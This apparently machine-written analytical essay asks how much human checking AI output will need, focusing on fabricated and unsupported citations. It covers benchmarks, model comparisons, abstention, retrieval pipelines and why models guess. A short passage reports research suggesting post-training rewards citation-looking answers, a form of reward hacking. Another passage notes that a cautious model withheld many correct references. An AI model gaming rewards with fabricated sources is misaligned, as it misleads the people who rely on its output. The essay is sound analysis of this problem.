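# Forecasting how much AI output people will have to check as models improve

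## What checking AI output costs and what a forecast must estimate

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write reports, legal briefs and literature reviews. Some of what they write is wrong, so people who rely on the text have to check it. *Verification burden* is the human time and money spent checking AI output and fixing the errors found. This burden may shrink as models improve, as many people expect, but the error rate (the share of checked items that are wrong) is only one of the factors that determine it, and often not the largest.

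### One report, forty references

Suppose a policy analyst gives a question to a deep research agent, a system that searches in many steps and then writes a long report with citations. The report has forty references, which is an ordinary number. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that helps peer reviewers check citations, and the manuscripts run through it had a median of 39 references.

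For each reference, the analyst has to find the source, usually by searching a database for the title, and check whether the authors, year, journal and identifier match the record. The analyst then opens the document, looks for the relevant passage, and decides whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Reading takes the longest, and the analyst may have to read a source more than once, because the same manuscripts had a median of about sixty claims that relied on a citation. Sometimes the analyst cannot read the source. Of 992 references that Mocan and colleagues tried to fetch, 231 had no free copy on the web, which would come to about nine in a report with forty references.

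Each step can turn up a different fault. A *fabricated reference* cites a paper, case or web page that does not exist. A reference with *wrong details* points to a real source but misdescribes it. When Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply missing references for biomedical passages, the models often gave a real paper with the right first author but invented coauthors (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*). An *unsupported citation* points to a real source that does not say what the report cites it for. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how often models make ungrounded claims, includes the example of a citation to the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions are meant to have answers that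 do not change over time.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts unsupported citations into nine kinds, from factual slips that are fairly easy to spot to errors of meaning, such as over-generalization, that only someone who understands the source will notice. Bad legal citations also vary in how hard they are to detect. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson list five kinds in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* A database lookup exposes cases that do not exist and case names that do not match their citations, but finding wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented holdings requires the opinion itself.

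Researchers classify citation errors differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, counts a citation of a real paper with altered author names as hallucinated. Topaz and colleagues count it as verifiable if the title and an identifier lead to the paper, and they score the accuracy of the author names separately. A percentage of "hallucinated references" therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it includes.

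Retrieval and abstention also affect the count. *Retrieval* means letting a model look up documents or search the web before or while it answers; without it, the model has only what it retained from training. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or to supply a reference, instead of guessing. When a model abstains, its fabrication rate depends on whether the declined requests are included in the total. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the requests. It fabricated 10.2% of all its responses, but 21.3% of the references it supplied.

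### References as a measuring instrument

A machine can look up whether a reference exists. For that reason, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed using references to study model errors, much as biologists use fruit flies to study genetics. They had each model produce 1,000 titles, searched the web for the exact wording, and marked a title as fabricated if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists labelled a hundred of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. Researchers can repeat this test on every new model, and few other kinds of error can be tested with so little effort.

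Software can remove fabricated references with the same lookup used to count them, so their rate may well fall faster than the rate of other errors. If it does, a forecast that uses fabricated references to stand for errors in general will overestimate how fast errors decline.

A reference count also leaves out uncited claims, arithmetic slips, faulty reasoning and facts the report should have mentioned. Computer code seldom comes with citations, so Fan and colleagues checked it for packages and functions that do not exist. Mocan and colleagues treat whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is correct as separate questions, since the source may itself be wrong.

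### The accounting

Three costs belong in the accounts:

- Checking time = documents × references per document × share checked × minutes per check
- Repair time = errors found × minutes per repair
- Harm = errors missed × cost of a missed error

Checking and repair together make up the verification burden. A forecast must also count the harm from missed errors, because otherwise the best policy would always be not to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, saving 28 minutes but passing both wrong figures on to somebody else. Missed errors can be expensive. A New York federal judge ordered an attorney who had filed false AI-generated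 citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The error rate affects how many errors a checker finds and misses, but not how long checking takes. A reader who checks everything opens forty sources whether eight are bad or none, because nobody knows which are bad before looking.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, build the same separation into a formal model of a worker who hands a task to an AI system. The expected cost of the task is

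C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w

Here C_a is the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) is the cost of checking with effort s. The AI gets the task right with probability p_a, checking catches an error with probability φ(s), and doing the task by hand costs C_w. The error rate, 1 − p_a, multiplies only the cost of redoing the work.

OpenAI's figures have the same structure. In *GDPval*, a test of models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the expected time is about 360 minutes per task. If graders always preferred the model's work, the expected time would fall to about 114 minutes, including 109 for review. GPT-5 is an old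 model by now, and losing a comparison more often meant a weaker draft than an unusable one, but neither point changes how review time enters the calculation.

For the forty-reference report, we assume that each check takes five minutes, roughly the pace of the people who labelled research claims for Fan and colleagues, and that repairing a bad reference by finding another source or rewriting the sentence takes fifteen. We also assume that the reader's *miss rate*, the share of real errors that a checker fails to notice, is zero for the references checked.

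| References checked | Share wrong | Checking (min) | Repair (min) | Total (min) | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 200 | 120 | 320 | 0 |
| 40 | 1% | 200 | 6 | 206 | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 50 | 30 | 80 | 6 |
| 10 | 1% | 50 | 1.5 | 51.5 | 0.3 |

With full checking, a twentyfold fall in errors cuts the total time by about a third, all of it from less repair. The checking time per error found rises from 25 minutes at a 20% error rate to 500 minutes at 1%, which is more than a working day. Few people will keep checking everything when errors are that rare. But if errors occur independently, about one report in three still contains at least one bad reference at the 1% rate. If the analyst checks only ten references per report, the job takes less than an hour and an average of 0.3 bad references get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error does.

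A lower error rate means more checking for some readers. An editor who checks a manuscript's 40 references one by one, and returns it at the first bad one, will check about five on average if 20% are wrong and about 33 if 1% are wrong. At five minutes per reference, the average checking time rises from about 25 minutes to about 165 as the error rate falls.

The minutes each check takes may not be fixed. Patwardhan and colleagues note that review probably gets quicker as professionals grow used to working with a model. Some of that speed comes from skill, but some comes from skimming, which means checking less. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal for limiting what reaches human reviewers, that greater accuracy reduces the work of judging content largely because reviewers skip some of it.

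The share checked can also fall with no gain in accuracy. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six document tasks from regulated finance. In a plain setup, the tools were right on 96% of items, but they stated no confidence, so a reviewer had to check all of the output. When Ahuja required the tools to cite sources and state a confidence, accuracy was 95% and the share needing review fell to 49%. The errors left after review stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. That result comes mostly from clean synthetic documents. When the tools summarized real filings, their stated confidence gave almost no indication of which claims were right.

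### Three forecasts that can disagree

The question of whether people will have to check less could be about the burden per item, per finished piece of work, or across society. The burden per item is the time a person spends checking one reference or claim, and the burden per finished piece of work is the time spent checking a whole report, brief or program. The total burden is the time everyone spends checking, which depends on how much AI output there is as well as how hard it is to check.

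The checking burdens per item, per report and in total can move in opposite directions. If better tools cut a check from five minutes to four, reports grow from forty references to sixty, and people commission three times as many reports, then checking everything takes a fifth less time per reference, a fifth more per report, and 3.6 times as much in total. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Liu and colleagues gave about a hundred legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the time lawyers gain from AI comes with a matching duty to check its output by hand.

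Harm can also rise despite better accuracy if volume grows enough. In an example from Naito, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half. The same text may also need checking more than once. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to do the work again. Limited human time caps how much can be checked, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes this limit in its model of what people can verify. Once checkers run out of hours, a smaller share of output is checked as volume grows, and the extra output leads to harm from missed errors instead of more checking work.

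People who doubt that the burden of checking will fall often add that rarer errors are harder to catch, which can mean three things. The first is that people who seldom see errors miss a larger share of them. The second is that as models improve, their crude mistakes disappear first, so the remaining errors look more like correct work and take longer to recognise. The third is that as errors become rarer, people must check more items to show that errors are rare before they have good grounds for checking less.

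## How often models invent references when working from memory

All three versions of the argument assume that errors are becoming rarer. Researchers have been testing that assumption for fabricated references since 2023. In their clearest tests, the model can't look up sources and has to work from memory. The largest models now fabricate far less than ChatGPT did in 2023, but the decline has been uneven, and a model that does well on one test can do badly on another.

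### The first measurements

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had the two models then behind ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), a later audit of ten models. The invented references often paired real authors' names with titles that nobody had published.

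The share of invented references fell from 55% to 18% in one generation of models, but it was no lower for GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test in which Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least twenty references. The model supplied 176 references and invented 35 of them, or 20%. Almost half of the 141 real ones had at least one wrong detail.

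How often GPT-4o invented references depended heavily on the subject. It invented 6% of its references on depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Narrowing the question raised the rate for binge eating disorder from 17% in a general overview to 46% in a review of digital treatments. Each review had only about thirty references, and Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the individual percentages are rough. Larger tests have since found the same pattern.

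### Twenty-six models, one task

The biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, from September 2026, is the broadest comparison. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it, including the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier that leads to the paper's record. None of the models could search the web. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came out in March 2023 and the newest, Claude Opus 4.8, in May 2026. Repeated runs with two wordings of the prompt produced 24,518 usable responses.

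A script then looked for each title in four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar), and a person reviewed every close match. Each response went into one of four classes:

| Outcome | What it means | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The paper exists and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The paper exists but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | None of the four indexes has a paper with that title | 55.4% |
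| Declined | The model supplied no reference | 1.7% |

Fabrication ran from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model that did not produce a single verifiable reference.

These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, because the task is hard. For 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fabrication they had found in print, so a paper that fits the sentence may not exist. They also asked for one specific reference, whereas a model writing a literature review can choose papers it recalls accurately.

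Among verifiable references, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time, mostly because models invented coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both produced verifiable references in about 77% of responses, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. Someone checking Sonnet 4.5's references would usually find the paper and then have to correct the names, which is quick because the record is already on the screen. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

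The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, while the published counts imply about 59% for the 21 older models. The five newer models ranged from 10.2% to 71.4%, and one of them, Mistral Small, produced half of their fabrications. The other four had a combined rate of about 24%. A pooled rate depends heavily on which models the testers happened to include, so a forecast should not extrapolate from it.

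### What declining does to the rate

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate of invented references only when the count includes the 52.1% of requests it declined. It invented 21.3% of the references it supplied, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 13% for Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of its requests, and every other model declined less than 3%.

Both ways of counting are useful for different purposes. Suppose an analyst asks for forty references and these rates hold. Opus 4.8 would supply about 19, of which four would be fake. GPT-5.5 would supply all forty, of which about six would be fake. At five minutes per reference, checking the first list takes a little over an hour and a half, and checking the second takes more than three hours. The analyst using Opus 4.8 still has 21 gaps to fill by other means, but can see those gaps without checking anything.

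Declining helps most if the model declines the requests it would otherwise get wrong. Some evidence suggests that Opus 4.8 did not do this well. Opus 4.6, released three months earlier, hardly ever declined. It gave a verifiable reference in 77.6% of responses and a fabricated one in 18.5%. For Opus 4.8, the verifiable share was 34.8%, or 43 percentage points lower, while the fabricated share fell by only 8 points. If both models could correctly cite roughly the same papers, the newer one withheld about five good references for every bad one. The comparison is loose, since the models differ in other ways and Topaz and colleagues collected only 382 responses from Opus 4.8. Still, it shows that a low fabrication rate can come from caution rather than better knowledge, and that caution also reduces the number of good references.

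### Newer models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer in one test removes many of the differences that confuse the overall averages. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, OpenAI's main models had these fabrication rates:

| Model | Released | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% |
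| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% |

The rate fell, stayed flat for nineteen months, and then dropped by more than half in four months. A forecaster looking at this series in December 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stopped.

Other tests also found little improvement between some model versions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored how well the details matched a real work, from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.876 and the later GPT-5.4 scored 0.884. Among Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 scored 0.570, lower than the older Llama 3.1 at 0.724, although both have 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

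The error rate for legal citations fell and then rose again across free ChatGPT models dating from late 2023 to late 2025. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight of these models with prompts modelled on real court filings that contained false citations. They looked up the resulting 8,000 or so case citations in two legal databases, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its place in the law reports. The rate was about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

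The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is too large to be chance (p = 0.001), though comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of several earlier releases makes a regression easier to find. The models compared are also the ones OpenAI gave to free users, and a company may choose a default model partly for its cost. This is still the relevant comparison for courts, since many people who represent themselves use the free version. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the regression is weak evidence about today's best models.

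Among smaller models, Naser found that the fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Both changes keep their direction but look much smaller under a looser matching rule. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, a model with web search found that 71 were real. If all references in that range count as real, the hallucination rate goes from 16.7% to 9.3% for the OpenAI pair and from 19.2% to 22.8% for the Anthropic pair.

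The fall to 11.4% may also overstate how much models have improved at citing from memory. Some of Naser's prompts gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. If the rates include references chosen from those lists, they understate how often models fabricate from memory. The understatement would be greatest for a model that added few references of its own, and GPT-5-mini supplied fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini in response to the same prompts.

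### The same model in two tests

Five models appear both in Naser's audit and in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Their fabrication rates have little in common:

| Model | Topaz and colleagues | Naser, strict matching | Naser, looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
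| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Haiku 4.5 did best of the five models in the test by Topaz and colleagues and worst in the other test. Its tendency to decline to give references explains only a small part of this difference. Of the references it did supply in the Topaz test, about 38% were invented, which was still the lowest rate of the five.

GPT-5.1's error rate varies by a similar amount. It was 6.57% on legal drafting. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models fill in the citations at nearly 64,000 places in scientific text, then searched a publication database for them. The search found 70.5% of GPT-5.1's citations. In a sample of those it missed, 79% were either fabricated or real works under a wrong title, which implies an overall error rate of about 23%. The rate depends on the field, the task and the definition of an error.

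### What holds across tests

The evidence is strong that large models invent references less often than they did in 2023. OpenAI's best model in the biomedical test fabricated about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5, and so did GPT-5.1 in the legal test, even after the regression. The two tests used different prompts, fields and definitions of fabrication, and models declining to give references does not explain the drop in either. The improvement has come in jumps rather than steadily with each release, and between the jumps fabrication rates stayed flat or rose for a year or more.

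Larger models also do better than smaller ones of the same generation. For every developer whose models Topaz and colleagues tested in several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. The rate was 36.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.2% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Naser also found that Maverick did better than Scout, and that GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano. Whether a developer publishes its model's weights makes little difference by comparison. In Naser's audit, the average rates were 41% for open models and 42% for closed ones.

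Models also invent references more often on topics that less has been written about. Naser's models fabricated 26.6% of references on language processing and AI, and 50.1% on structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could name a paper's authors. They failed almost every time on papers with two citations or fewer, and made fewer errors on papers with more citations.

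Smith and colleagues combined size and topic in one formula. Their score, which also takes into account whether a reference is relevant to the topic, follows

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model scores 0.5 on a topic, a model with ten times as many parameters would score 0.81 on it, and the original model would score 0.61 on a topic with ten times as much literature. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores across the 16 open models it was fitted to. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other authors compared its results with human checks and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

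The average rate of invented references can fall a long way while people working on obscure subjects see much less improvement. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study whose size is public, scored 0.90 on climate change, a subject with more than a million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. According to the formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

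Better models also attempt more obscure references. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 models recalled, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A model that names only famous papers can have a low fabrication rate without knowing much, while a more knowledgeable model may lose some of its advantage by citing papers it only partly remembers. This could hide progress in any test that lets the model choose what to cite. It does not explain the regression in legal citations, though, because the GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases, yet one GPT-4o release had the lowest fabrication rate.

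### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often invent a source when they cannot recall one, whereas a person would usually admit to not remembering. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so the model can get it right even in sentences it has never seen. A person's birthday or a paper's author list follows no such pattern, so the model can reliably get it right only if it retained that fact. If it didn't, a false version looks just as plausible as the true one.

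Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. Take any language model and use it as a judge: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and false otherwise. If the judge often confuses true and false statements, the model must also be generating false ones. In symbols,

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. It should be smaller still for references, because there are so many ways to make up a plausible title. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern: a model fresh from pretraining will get at least as large a share of them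 wrong as the share that appeared only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appeared once, expect errors on at least a fifth of birthdays. Most papers that few people cite are probably in a similar position, which fits the results on rare topics.

A model could still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Developers could teach it to do that in the second stage, post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. If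 it lost nine points, the threshold would be 90%. Someone who has to check forty references would probably prefer a rule closer to the last one. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they doubt that a few extra tests of hallucination can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

The argument about scoring is plausible, but the direct evidence is mixed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models before and after post-training on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, some of which had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple automatic evaluator that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed.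 It rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

These results fit the idea that training rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also registered a more specific prediction in advance, that the increase would be largest on the questions where fabrication is most tempting, and it was wrong. The results would look much the same if post-training only taught models to do what a prompt asks. Distinguishing between these explanations would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The models were also fairly small, between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and almost never abstained even when the prompt allowed it, so the results may not generalize well to a model like Opus 4.8.

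Training with search tools may add to the problem. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from three Chinese developers and found more fabricated references per response in the newer ones. This was true even where the share of references that were fabricated had not risen, because the newer models cited many more references. The paper suggests that models that learn to cite sources while searching keep citing when search is off, and invent references they would otherwise have looked up, but its evidence does not isolate that cause.

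Naser reports that models produced no citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any, and concludes that requesting citations causes models to fabricate them. But those prompts told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows that models can follow this instruction, not what they do when a prompt neither requests nor forbids citations.

### Models released since May 2026

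If scoring shapes how readily models guess, developers should be able to change this tendency, and current leading models do differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

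A guess rate differs from an error rate because its denominator excludes the questions the model answered correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest will be wrong on about 6% of all questions. One that answers half correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest will be wrong on only 2%, but will leave 48% unanswered.

The best recent evidence on invented citations comes from Thai law. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 33 models the facts of 500 decided court cases and asked for the verdict, the reasoning and the applicable sections of law. In one condition, the models had no search tool. A program then checked the sections they cited against a database of Thai statutes, excluding citations it could not confirm or rule out.

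Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692 and Gemini 4 Carbon three of 3,995. Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2% of the sections it cited. Among the three models that also appear in the Artificial Analysis figures, the ones that guess more also invented more, but three models are too few to establish a link, and all three rates are tiny. Among small open models, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, with 30 billion parameters, invented 53% of the sections it cited, and GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. The gap between large and small models is at least as wide here as in the older tests.

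A rate of zero in 6,157 is remarkable, but statutes are easier to cite than papers. A country has a limited number of laws, and each law's sections are numbered in order, so someone who knows a law's name can guess a section number and will usually hit one that exists. Guessing a paper's title almost never produces a real one. The errors fit this explanation. Of 19,815 invented citations across all 33 models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and only 3,606 named a real law with a section it does not have. Claude Fable 5.1 may therefore not do as well on the biomedical passages, where GPT-5.5 failed one time in seven.

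The sections a model cites also have to be the right ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using a score that is 1 when the two lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Working from memory, the large providers' models scored between 0.26 and 0.60, apart from one specialised legal model that scored 0.12. They left out sections the court had relied on, cited others it had not, or did both, and checking that each cited section exists would not catch these errors.

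## What web search and retrieval change

A model that can search can find a page, read it and copy the address instead of relying on memory for its sources. This makes invented references much rarer, but it does less to ensure that a cited source supports the text that cites it.

### How a search-using model produces a citation

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, describe a wrong answer that followed a successful search. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's website, got 18 results, opened none of them, and answered yes with a link to an old article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive five months earlier.

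A citation like this takes five steps, and an error can occur at any of them. The model first writes a search query. A badly worded query misses the best source, and a query with a mistaken assumption may favour pages that repeat it. Luna's query included Chriss's name and the word "CEO", which probably favoured older pages.

The search engine then returns a list of results, each with an address and a snippet of text. The list may not include the right page. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that most retrieval systems match wording, so a legal search can return a similar-sounding rule from the wrong jurisdiction or period.

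Next, the model opens some of the pages or relies on the snippets alone. Some pages are behind paywalls or in formats the model can't read. The model then writes its text, often compressing several sources into a sentence or two, and it can drop a qualification, mix up two findings or add a number from memory.

Finally, the model attaches a link. It can pick the wrong page from those it found, cite only one of the two sources a sentence needs, or make up an address instead of copying one. Only this last step can produce an invented address. Mistakes in the earlier steps usually leave the reader with a working link to a real page.

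Deep research agents divide these steps among several models. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three open-source agents on twenty research questions. In each agent, some models search and summarise, others write notes with citations, and a coordinating model assembles the report. A judge model compared sampled sentences from each model with the material that model had received. People also labelled fifty sentences, and the judge's labels matched theirs 76% of the time.

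The models made the fewest mistakes when handling one document at a time, with error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the model that wrote notes from several sources made them in 71%. These mistakes include missing citations, incomplete citations and invented content.

In AI-Q's finished reports, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. The figure was 28.5% for the second agent and 7.1% for the third, which runs on a small open model and often cited sources for statistics it had made up. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's reports came from the coordinating model. Roughly a third of the errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation faults. A sentence with a missing citation may still be true, but the reader has to find a source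 for it.

### The same questions with and without search

HalluHard, a February 2026 test by Fan and colleagues, shows how much search changes a given model's errors. It has 950 starting questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt outside coding asks for citations.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the questions in each domain except coding and took up to five claims from each answer. A judge model searched for each cited source, using the full text where available, and checked whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. On about 120 claims that two people had labelled, its verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time for references and 88% of the time for content.

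In the research domain, search cut reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. These rates are high partly because the questions are hard. Half of the questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

The two kinds of failure overlap, since an invented paper can't support anything. Fan and colleagues also report the share of claims that failed either check. Subtracting the reference failures from that share leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly described source that does not support them:

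| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, from memory | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from fewer wrong references. The share of its claims whose source was real but did not support them barely changed, while for Opus 4.5 that share halved.

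Part of the gap between the models may exist because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so GPT-5.2 may often have cited papers it had not read in full. That limit may have been lifted since February, in which case search should now reduce content failures by more than these figures show.

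Search helped less with legal questions. With search, the share of claims that failed either check fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Research tools built for lawyers

Many of those legal questions came from an earlier study in which Magesh and colleagues tested products that retrieve documents from professional legal databases. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and graded every answer by hand. They registered the questions before running the test, and the results passed peer review.

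An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or an unsupported citation. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4, which had no search tool, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% and accurate ones to 19%, so about half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

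Many of the errors involved real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it supported an earlier decision by citing the California case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool attributed to the US Supreme Court the opposite of its actual holding on repaying fraudulent loans. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

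Magesh and colleagues ran the test in spring 2024, and LLRX (2026), an online journal about legal research, advises caution in applying the results to current products. The percentages are per answer, and each answer may contain several citations, so they aren't comparable with the rates per claim in the table above.

### Web addresses that never existed

Even with search, models make up some links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to load the web addresses that eight search models and two deep research agents had cited in response to 100 research questions. If a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must once have existed, and as invented if it did not.

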